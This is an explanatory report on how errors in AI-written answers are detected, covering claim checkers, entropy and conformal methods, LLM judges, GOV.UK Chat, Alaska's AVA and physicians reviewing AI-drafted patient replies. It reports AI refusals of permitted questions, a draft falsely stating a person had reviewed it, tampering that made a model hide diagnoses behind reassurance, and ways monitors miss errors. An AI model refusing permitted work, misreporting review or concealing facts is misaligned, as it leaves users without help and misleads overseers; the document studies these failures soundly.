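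The catch rate was much worse. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the study confirmed, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. These rates could be too high because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged. The doctor's review gives a rough cross-check. If 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, the checker caught 284 errors and missed about 450, a catch rate of 39%.

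Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors that the checker still rejected when the rewriting stopped. The answers had about seven accepted claims each. If 3.2% of those claims were wrong and the errors were independent, roughly a fifth of answers would contain at least one wrong claim.

Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the researchers counted in final answers. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker wrongly rejected, 15 became errors because the model rewrote them. A pipeline that sends rejected claims to a person instead of the model avoids this harm.

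Two thirds of the 59 errors gave a wrong number or misstated the strength of a recommendation. One error the checker accepted gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A simple rule comparing numbers might have caught it. Limiting the search to the relevant section of the right guideline helped a little, with three runs catching 47 of the 59 errors, compared with 42 when the search covered everything.

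A checker can do better when the reference text is short and matches the answer closely. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a model edited replies to patients to make them more empathetic, and a checker compared each edited reply with the original. Two urologists, who did not see the checker's results, found possibly invented or inaccurate content in 32 of 163 replies. The checker had flagged a matching fact in 29 of those 32 (91%), though its precision on individual facts was moderate.

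### Measuring disagreement between repeated answers

Software can check an answer without a source by asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to SelfCheckGPT in 2023 and to work on semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues in 2024.

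Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The model answers the question K times, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "£300 a year" and "You would receive £300 annually" therefore belong together. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

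Suppose a model answers the question about the heating grant ten times. Six answers give the amount as £300, three as £450 and one as £250. Then:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Dividing by ln 10, the highest possible value with ten answers, gives a score of 0.39. The score is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if all ten differ. The organisation sets a threshold, and the system withholds any answer that scores above it or sends it to a person.

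Comparing sampled answers can miss an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers had the same meaning, and therefore zero entropy, on questions where models had hallucinated. The share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. An outdated grant page would also lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. Taking more samples does not help because, as Cai and colleagues note, it reduces random variation but can leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

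Software can also check an answer using the probabilities the model assigned to its words. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that, on six of seven datasets, these probabilities tended to separate hallucinated from sound answers even when all the answers sampled for a question agreed, though the two groups overlapped substantially.

Long answers are harder to group, because two of them may agree on the amount but differ on the deadline. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that existing methods are unstable when grouping answers of varying length. They improved detection by also rephrasing the question. In medicine, the same uncertainty score may not mean the same thing for every kind of question. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) cites a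 comparison of ten open models by Testoni and Calixto, who found that the reliability of such scores varied with the clinical specialty and type of question.

### Removing claims until a target is met

A score is useful only with a threshold, and conformal methods set the threshold from data. The version for written answers, which *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) attributes to Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024, removes the least certain claims until the answers meet a stated error target. A simple version works as follows:

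1. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and people label every claim in its answers as correct or wrong.
2. Software gives each claim a confidence score, such as how often it recurs when the model answers again.
3. For each calibration answer, software finds the lowest threshold that would remove every wrong claim.
4. It sorts these thresholds and picks one high enough for the target. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 10% of answers with any error, it picks the 90th lowest.
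5. In each new answer, it deletes every claim that does not clear this threshold.

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of new answers will contain no wrong claim. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the method then has to delete more claims.

Deleting claims can make an answer misleading. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and an answer about the heating grant includes a false claim that payments are backdated, which scores 0.40. The method deletes that claim, but if the savings limit scores 0.80, it is deleted too. The woman with £15,000 in the bank again receives an answer that is true but misleading, which counts as a success under this method. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) found that its alternative, which favours answers with high overall scores, was more useful than deleting claims afterwards, especially when the claims depended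 on one another.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions and answers resemble the calibration set, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that when the threshold was calibrated on claims written by GPT-4, answers from another model could miss the target, especially a strict one. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), changing the settings used to run a model can also break the assumption, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

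*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee holds on average but not for each type of case separately, so a benefits service could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse on rarely used grants. The service would also need new calibration data after a budget changed the rates, which is when errors are most likely.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can assess qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as whether advice is dangerously overconfident. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it receives besides the answer. In Ghafouri's experiment, judges given only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. When a planted error left the final answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty run no more often than the correct one. With the full record of the agent's work, the six judges caught between 71% and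 96% of errors.

The judges had trouble detecting when an agent misreported a value from the record, even when they had the evidence. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that passed a faulty run, and in nine of them the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the value and the record. Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version missed none.

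*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o the easier task of comparing answers about hospital discharge summaries with reference answers that clinicians had verified. The researchers compared its verdicts on 100 answers with the majority view of three medical students. A judge that relies on reference answers is suited to tests before launch.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a judge without reference answers. GPT-5.4-nano looked for clinical answers that gave definite advice on too little information, and three doctors rated a sample of the answers without seeing its verdicts. These are the rates from the medical studies:

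| Check | Material | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checker, one run (Masimov and colleagues) | Claims about heart guidelines | 36–41% | About 2% |
| GPT-4o with reference answers (Liao and colleagues) | Answers about discharge summaries | 85% (11 of 13) | 5% (4 of 87) |
| GPT-5.4-nano (Afrasyab) | Clinical answers | 100% (6 of 6) | 45% |
| Six judges with the full record (Ghafouri) | Actions in a record system | 71–96% | 1–14% |

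The rows can't be used to rank the checks, because each check faced different errors and had different evidence available. One catch rate was measured on 13 bad answers and another on 6. GPT-5.4-nano caught every bad answer but also flagged nearly half of the safe ones. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to real faults.

The choice of model used to judge answers can change a study's result. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to list the missing evidence before answering. The prompt cut the share of overconfident answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers. Two doctors assessed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe, and they found all 46 safe.

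Neither figure reflects the prompt's effect on cases with complete information, where it cut the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 50%, mainly because the models gave no diagnosis. A judge that checks only for overconfidence counts those refusals as safe.

An automated judge may assess one quality of an answer well and another badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, since a judge that agrees with clinicians about completeness may not agree with them about safety.

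### Correcting a judge's error rate

If a judge flags 12% of answers, the true error rate is probably not 12%. Some of the flagged answers are correct, and some wrong answers went unflagged. Let e be the true error rate, TPR the judge's catch rate and FPR its false-alarm rate. Then:

observed rate = e × TPR + (1 − e) × FPR

Rearranging gives the correction:

e = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

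If a judge flags 12% of all answers, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated share of wrong answers is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers of which 93 are wrong, the judge would flag about 75 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 907 correct ones, for a total of about 120, or 12%. The correction estimates how many answers are wrong but does not identify them.

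The formula comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Liao and colleagues apply it to accuracy rather than errors, so their TPR is the share of correct answers that the judge passes (95.4%) and their FPR is the share of wrong answers that it passes (15.4%). The correction lowered the estimated accuracy of BioMistral, a small medical model, from 53.8% to 48.1% and raised that of Qwen3-8B from 92.4% to 96.3%. This widened the measured gap between the two models by almost 10 percentage points.

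However, the corrected figures are much less certain than they look. The FPR of 15.4% is based on only 13 wrong answers, 2 of which the judge passed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 42%. BioMistral's corrected accuracy would be about 54% at the low end of that range and 22% at the high end. The medical students who set the standard also often disagreed with one another. The paper describes the sample as 63 answers that the judge had passed and 37 that it had failed, but its results show 85 and 15.

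The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the answers being measured as on the sample that the doctors reviewed. Afrasyab's figures show that this assumption can fail. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 49.3% of answers as overconfident. With a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, the corrected figure is about 8%. Under the prompt that asked for missing evidence, the judge flagged only 24.7%, and the formula gives a negative number, so the false-alarm rate must have been lower for those answers than for the sample.

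A judge's error also seems to vary with the model that wrote the answers. As a judge, GPT-5.4-nano had a rate of unsafe verdicts 54 points higher than Sonnet's on answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points higher on answers from Grok 4.3. An organisation that changes its model or prompt should therefore have people label a new sample before it corrects the judge's figures again.

### Omissions that readers of the answer cannot see

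An LLM judge or a person who reads only the answer is unlikely to notice a missing fact. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by tampering with a model's input so that it would leave diagnoses out of its summaries of hospital letters and offer reassurance instead. An LLM judge looked for signs of manipulation in the summaries alone and flagged 1 or 2 of 50, depending on the tampering method. Two physicians who read a sample of the summaries also flagged almost none of those with omissions.

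Neither the judge nor the physicians could compare the summary with the letter, so the experiment does not show that a reader with the source would miss the omission. The researchers also caused the omissions deliberately, and ordinary ones might be easier or harder to notice. But a patient who reads a chatbot's answer usually has no source to compare it with either.

An automatic judge may miss omissions even when it has access to the source. Ghafouri cites a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting omissions. A more promising approach is to list the facts an answer must contain and check for each one, as in the recall calculation above.

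Hauke and colleagues used a separate model to translate the first model's internal activity into words, and a judge that read this text detected the tampering in 45 to 49 of the 50 cases. This method requires access to the first model's internal activity, which organisations that rent a commercial model usually lack. The researchers also cite a warning that such translations may partly reflect what the translating model has learned rather than what the first model is doing.

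### When a second model makes the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent judge models from different companies are of one another. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one text supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither, which is essentially what a claim checker does. The study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items.

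Kohli calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above about 2.6. By the same formula, a second judge adds less than half an independent vote.

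The panel of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagreed about many of these items, which probably made the models look worse. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

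Using models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than the rest, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of model built for grading.

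Masimov and colleagues tested a second checker on medical text by having GPT-5.4 review every claim that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected. GPT-5.4 also rejected 234 of the 284 real errors, but it rejected 113 of the 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines too. In a sample of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, it disagreed with only 11. At that rate, it would have rejected only a handful of the 235 if the two models' false alarms were independent. Some of the shared false alarms may come from the evidence rather than the models, because both received the same passages.

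Acting only on claims that both judges rejected would raise the share of rejections that were real errors from 47% to 61%, but the pipeline would miss 50 of the 284 real errors. Among the claims that the first judge accepted, 3 of the 11 that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 that it also accepted. An organisation could use these disagreements to choose which claims a person reads.

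Han addressed shared errors with a different kind of check. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses one selectively, checking a claim against a source when a panel of judges without sources has approved it but the risk of a shared mistake is high.

In Ghafouri's experiment, combining six judges was only slightly better than using the best one alone, because their errors largely overlapped. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors and the rules caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The judges caught every wrong code, which the rules always missed. The rules caught 70% of misreported values, while the majority vote caught only 35%. This comparison does not show how many false alarms the rules would add in a real hospital, because the only correct runs Ghafouri included were ones that had already passed the rules.

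## GOV.UK Chat: a public pipeline with no human reading each answer

GOV.UK Chat answers the British public's questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government services. The Government Digital Service opened it to all users of the GOV.UK app in spring 2026. Software does all the checking before an answer reaches the user, and no member of staff reads it first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an official record of the system in October 2025. Under "human review", the record lists only the user, who can see which pages an answer came from and should check them.

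### One question through the system

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment. The government reclaims the payment from people whose total taxable income is above £35,000, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), so the right answer depends on the person's other income.

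The chatbot can draw only on pages that have passed a filter. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and software removes the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reports 80,000 at launch. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the new version goes to the search index, so a correction should reach the chatbot quickly, but a page that the department has forgotten to correct remains available to it. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the sources exclude the manuals in which HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, explains the rules in detail to its own staff.

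Software splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps the headings above it and a description of its page, so a rule is less likely to appear without the heading that limits who it applies to.

Software first rejects any question in which it finds an email address, phone number or card number. It would not detect a pension of £33,000. A language model then judges whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into giving an inappropriate response. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, this check returns a pass or fail.

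Next, the model routes the question by choosing from a fixed set of responses. It can return a greeting, decline to give advice, ask the user to clarify, or search for an answer. The Government Digital Service lets the model choose based on its interpretation of what the user wants, instead of using a fixed decision path. The model could plausibly have declined the pension question as a request for advice, asked about the person's total income, or treated it as an ordinary question. LITRG received an answer, so the model evidently did the last of these.

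The search step uses Amazon's Titan model to compare the meaning of the question with that of the passages. It then adjusts the ranking with a weight for each document type. Data scientists and content specialists set these weights after reviewing every document type on GOV.UK. The weights should place current guidance above, say, an old announcement on the same subject. The search seems to have worked here, because the answer linked to the correct guidance.

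A Claude model from the American company Anthropic then writes the answer. It receives the passages as structured data, with labelled fields for the text, headings and page description, and has instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance. Its output is also structured and includes the pages it used, which helps to prevent invented links. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the model should give a partial answer and point to the nearest relevant page. The answer LITRG received began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The suggestion to check whether the person's income was over the threshold came only afterwards.

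### What the last automatic check looks for

Before GOV.UK Chat releases an answer, another call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules. The model returns "false" if the answer broke no rules, or "true" with the numbers of the rules it broke. The documentation gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples. DSIT describes a filter for advice, language, tone and quality. Neither description mentions comparing each claim in the answer with the retrieved pages or looking for missing conditions. The pension answer, which contained no personal data or political rhetoric, passed the check.

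According to *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers' record of their decision, they added the check after colleagues who tried to make the system misbehave exposed problems that the developers did not think better instructions to the model could fix. They considered training a special model or making a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. To meet the deadline for the first pilot, they chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o that covered all the rules. When they wrote the record, they still had to assess how often the check would block acceptable answers. The service's published accounts of the pilots do not report that rate or how often the check catches unacceptable answers.

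The service has since replaced GPT-4o. In the October 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4 routed the question, wrote the answer and checked it. A single model is simpler to run. If it misses its own mistakes when checking, that may matter little for tone or political content, but it would matter more if the service came to rely on the check for factual accuracy.

The final check also delays the answer. In the second pilot, users waited an average of 10.7 seconds. Satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers, and users liked seeing the first part of an answer while the rest was still being written. But a check that needs the whole answer cannot stop a sentence the user has already read, so the service would have to redesign some of its guardrails before it could show answers this way.

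### How the service grades its answers

The service judges each version of the chatbot on six criteria. The first three are groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness. The fourth, relevance and answer rate, covers whether the answer addresses the question and whether the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly. The fifth, reliability, means consistent performance and answers. The sixth, reputational safety, means avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate content that could damage trust in the government.

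Developers aimed for every change to improve performance on at least one of the six criteria without worsening it on another. The criteria can conflict. For example, a stricter rule against giving advice may improve reputational safety but lower the answer rate.

The service evaluates the system in three ways. The first is automated testing on stored questions with ideal answers, using software called *govuk-chat-evaluation* that tests one component at a time. For routing, it can compare the model's chosen route with the correct one. For written answers, an LLM judge scores qualities such as groundedness and the share of expected facts included. The software can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, which at least separates the grading model from the writing model.

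The second is manual evaluation, in which content designers and subject experts from several departments read conversations. It also includes red teaming, where testers from bodies such as the AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, try to make the system fail. The third is live monitoring, in which software tracks answers and flags possible problems for staff to review. These reviews can help improve the system, but they happen after the user has received the answer.

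### Two pilots with different users

After smaller tests in 2023, the service ran two public pilots. The figures below come mainly from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
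| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

In the web pilot, researchers also studied how people used the chatbot. In 99 remote sessions, participants each tried five timed tasks. Fifteen people kept diaries for a week, and researchers analysed 4,764 user journeys. The app pilot was smaller and focused on what had changed. It lasted four weeks, and 144 people compared different answer speeds and ways of displaying an answer.

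In the web pilot, some people received no answer because they had phrased their questions in ways the system could not confidently answer. The service therefore made the chatbot ask clarifying questions. It reports that the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. Some users also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. The chatbot cannot yet hand a conversation over to one, but the service is working on it.

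In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, so they probably come from the app pilot's small survey. If so, the true share of users who found it useful could plausibly be from about 59% to 84%.

The service also counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same claim for the October 2025 pilot alone. If the service counted only the questions that its own check had flagged, it would have missed any successful attempt that the check did not recognise. Even if the count is complete, no failures in 508 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, and later attackers may be more skilled. DSIT acknowledges in its record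 that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail. Blocking jailbreaks improves security but does not make the answer to an honest question about a pension more reliable.

### What 90% accuracy means

The service's main result is that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, rating an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. According to the service, inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question.

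"Accurate" here therefore means something close to accurate and complete, which is stricter than having no false statements, so a 10% failure rate does not mean that one answer in ten contains a hallucination. But the published figure combines harmless gaps with errors that could cost someone money, without a breakdown by severity. Assessors could also disagree about whether an answer meets the standard. LITRG's pension answer eventually mentioned the income threshold, so one assessor might pass it as complete while another might fail it for its first sentence.

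If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions that GOV.UK Chat answers, and it answers 88% of in-scope questions, then about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer. Out of 1,000 in-scope questions, 792 would get a fully accurate answer, 88 would get one that is wrong or incomplete, and 120 would get no answer.

This calculation assumes that the 90% leaves out unanswered questions. That is very likely if both figures come from the same set of questions, because a system that answers only 88% of questions cannot answer 90% of them accurately. However, the figures may come from different samples, or the assessors may have counted some refusals as accurate. The 120 people who got no answer can still search the website or call a helpline, so they are not necessarily worse off than the 88 who got a flawed one.

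The service reports that performance stayed the same after a quiet release on 26 March 2026. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. If only half of these were in scope, the pilot's rates would imply about 660 wrong or incomplete answers in seven weeks. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, so most of them had not yet tried the chatbot.

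### Why the checks cannot take credit for the gain

Going from 76% to 90% cut the share of inadequate answers by more than half, from 24% to 10%. Between the first benchmark and the last, the team replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, improved how the system split and ranked documents, rewrote the instructions to the model, and added clarifying questions. The team attributes the gain to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models, but does not say how much came from each.

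The two pilots also had different users. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that the first pilot was for business users, who reached the chatbot through links on 30 business support pages. The second was open to people testing a general government app. Questions about company tax may be harder than questions about renewing a driving licence, so easier questions may explain part of any improvement between the pilots.

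The starting accuracy is also unclear. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 80% of answers in the first user test, in November 2023, were accurate. That test came before both pilots, but the service later called a lower figure, 76%, its earliest benchmark. The service may have re-marked old answers to a stricter standard or used different questions. Measured from 80%, the gain would be 10 percentage points instead of 14.

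The guardrails probably contributed little to this number, because their published rules mostly concern things other than factual accuracy. Limiting the sources and ranking them better seem more likely to have helped, but that is also a guess without a controlled comparison. The team may already have some of the results needed for that comparison, since it says it measures every change and its evaluation software tests components separately.

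The service also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gives no scores. CitizenQuery-UK could provide an independent comparison, since the Open Data Institute is releasing the questions and code.

### Outside tests after the launch

LITRG asked the chatbot a range of common tax questions in May 2026, and some of the answers were good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return, the chatbot correctly replied that the amount was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income. It added that other circumstances might still require a return and explained how else HMRC collects the tax. LITRG called this answer comprehensive and useful.

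In another answer, the chatbot wrongly told LITRG that giving a house to a sister would not lead to any capital gains tax, which is a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The tax system generally treats a gift as a sale at market price, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money. Someone who relied on the answer could face a large and unexpected bill.

A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and it replied only that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, she received a message that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. Rewording the question did not help.

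The first replies look like routing decisions, and the later message looks like the output check withholding an answer the model had already written. If so, the routing step was unreliable, because it treated much the same question differently on different attempts. Whether the refusal was a mistake depends on where the line between information and advice should fall. Published guidance on gifts and exemptions could have answered part of the question without recommending anything. The chatbot also answered LITRG's more personal question with a flat "no".

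The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among the questions the chatbot can handle. Answering the second half would mean judging one person's eligibility, although the service says the chatbot does not give advice.

Which? received mixed answers to its other questions. On rental income, the chatbot gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. But it left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It also did not mention Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that has applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When the writer asked about that system directly, the chatbot explained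 it in detail, so the information was among its sources.

Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who now comments on tax policy, gave further examples to The Times. Horton (2026) reports in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that they concerned capital gains tax and the income limit for tax-free childcare. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes the childcare exchange second-hand. The question was how a £1,000 rise in income from £99,000 would affect a parent's eligibility. The chatbot reportedly replied that the parent would remain eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level.

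That reply could be literally correct. Parents lose the support when their expected adjusted net income, which can differ from their salary, goes over £100,000, and this parent might have exactly £100,000. But the reply did not mention the limit, so a parent one pound away from losing the support would not have known. The chatbot also did not ask about other income. Neidle called the answers misleading, but DSIT told National Technology News, in *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions.

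These tests do not establish an error rate. A chatbot that is 90% accurate would give about two inadequate answers to 20 questions, and would have an 88% chance of giving at least one. Testers also have good reason to publish the most striking failures. LITRG thought its results pointed to lower accuracy on tax, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only one subject. Accuracy could average 90% across all topics and still be lower for tax. Tax is one of the subjects users ask about most, so accuracy by topic would be more useful than another overall average.

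The tests are more useful for showing what kinds of errors get through. In the pension, childcare and rental income cases, the chatbot left out or played down a condition that could change what the user should do. The published guardrail rules do not target such omissions. A clarifying question about total income might have prevented the pension and childcare errors, but only if the routing step had detected that a fact was missing.

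Tax Adviser's article of 21 July 2026 appears to be the most recent outside assessment, but it repeats LITRG's findings without new tests. The latest published evidence therefore describes the chatbot as it was around its launch. The chatbot may have improved since then, or may now use a different model.

### When the user is the last check

The chatbot provides links and warnings but leaves the final check to users, who came to it because they did not know the answer. How well this works depends on how many users open the links and notice when an answer leaves out a condition. The service reports that users appreciated being able to check the sources, but its published results do not show how often they did so or what errors they found.

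In an earlier test, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The pension answer would be particularly risky for these users because its first sentence appears to settle the question.

Which? explains that users who act on a wrong answer must still pay the tax they owe and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice only if it was reasonable to rely on that advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The app repeatedly tells people to check its answers, so Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to get a penalty overturned.

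Public Sector Network reports that Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The service's published account of the pilots includes no comparison with helpline staff. Such a comparison would need to cover the whole conversation, because an adviser can ask about other income before answering. It should also count people who cannot get through on the phone, since some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day.

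### A narrower chatbot in Alaska

The Alaska Court System's chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), also sends its answers straight to the public, but it covers only probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. Court Leader (2026), a podcast for court managers, dates its release to January 2026. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* states that the chatbot uses only the court's own webpages and gives links so users can check its answers.

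Legal staff prepared much of AVA's material by hand, turning legal documents into pairs of questions and answers instead of having software continually collect webpages, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. The Government Digital Service could not easily do this across tens of thousands of pages, and it avoids fixes aimed at individual questions for the same reason. Even with this preparation, early tests of AVA with 91 questions exposed hallucinations, including incorrect legal principles that the model had inferred. One kind of test question was which form a person should submit in a given situation, according to an archived news report in the AI Incident Database.

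Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* reports that the project was planned for three months but took more than a year, and that its leaders scaled back their original goal of matching the help that staff give at the court's self-help centre.

The team also cut its list of test questions from 91 to about 15, although users can still ask anything about probate. Lawyers can review a short list more quickly after each change, and it can show whether known errors have returned, but it is much less useful for estimating the overall error rate. If all 15 answers were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, compared with about 3% if all 91 were correct. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble what users ask. The court keeps transcripts of real conversations and may invite outside organisations to audit them and publish the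 results, which would give a better estimate than either list.

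## Clinicians approving drafted replies to patients

Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages generally have a clinician approve each reply before it is sent, whereas GOV.UK Chat sends its answers straight to the public. In an experiment that planted errors in drafted replies, physicians missed about two thirds of them, although a careful clinician could in principle catch any kind of error, including the omissions that automatic checks miss.

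### From message to reply

A patient sends a message through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's electronic record. Software passes the message and some of the patient's details, such as the last visit note, to a language model, which drafts a reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. In the usual design, the clinician sees the draft below the patient's message and can send it, edit it, or discard it and write a new reply.

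*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) reproduces a drafted reply to a patient whose knee had improved but whose elbow hurt. The 103-word draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physiotherapy, and the physician sent a 59-word reply instead. The draft ended with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited it, although nobody had yet done so. A patient can learn from such a line that a review step exists, but not whether the clinician looked for errors.

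### Four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed AI drafts for 18 simulated messages and edited them before "sending" them.

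Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. The average physician missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four before sending the replies.

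Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Another four to eight physicians per draft changed something but did not fix the error. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinician who edited a reply also checked its facts.

Still, in a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

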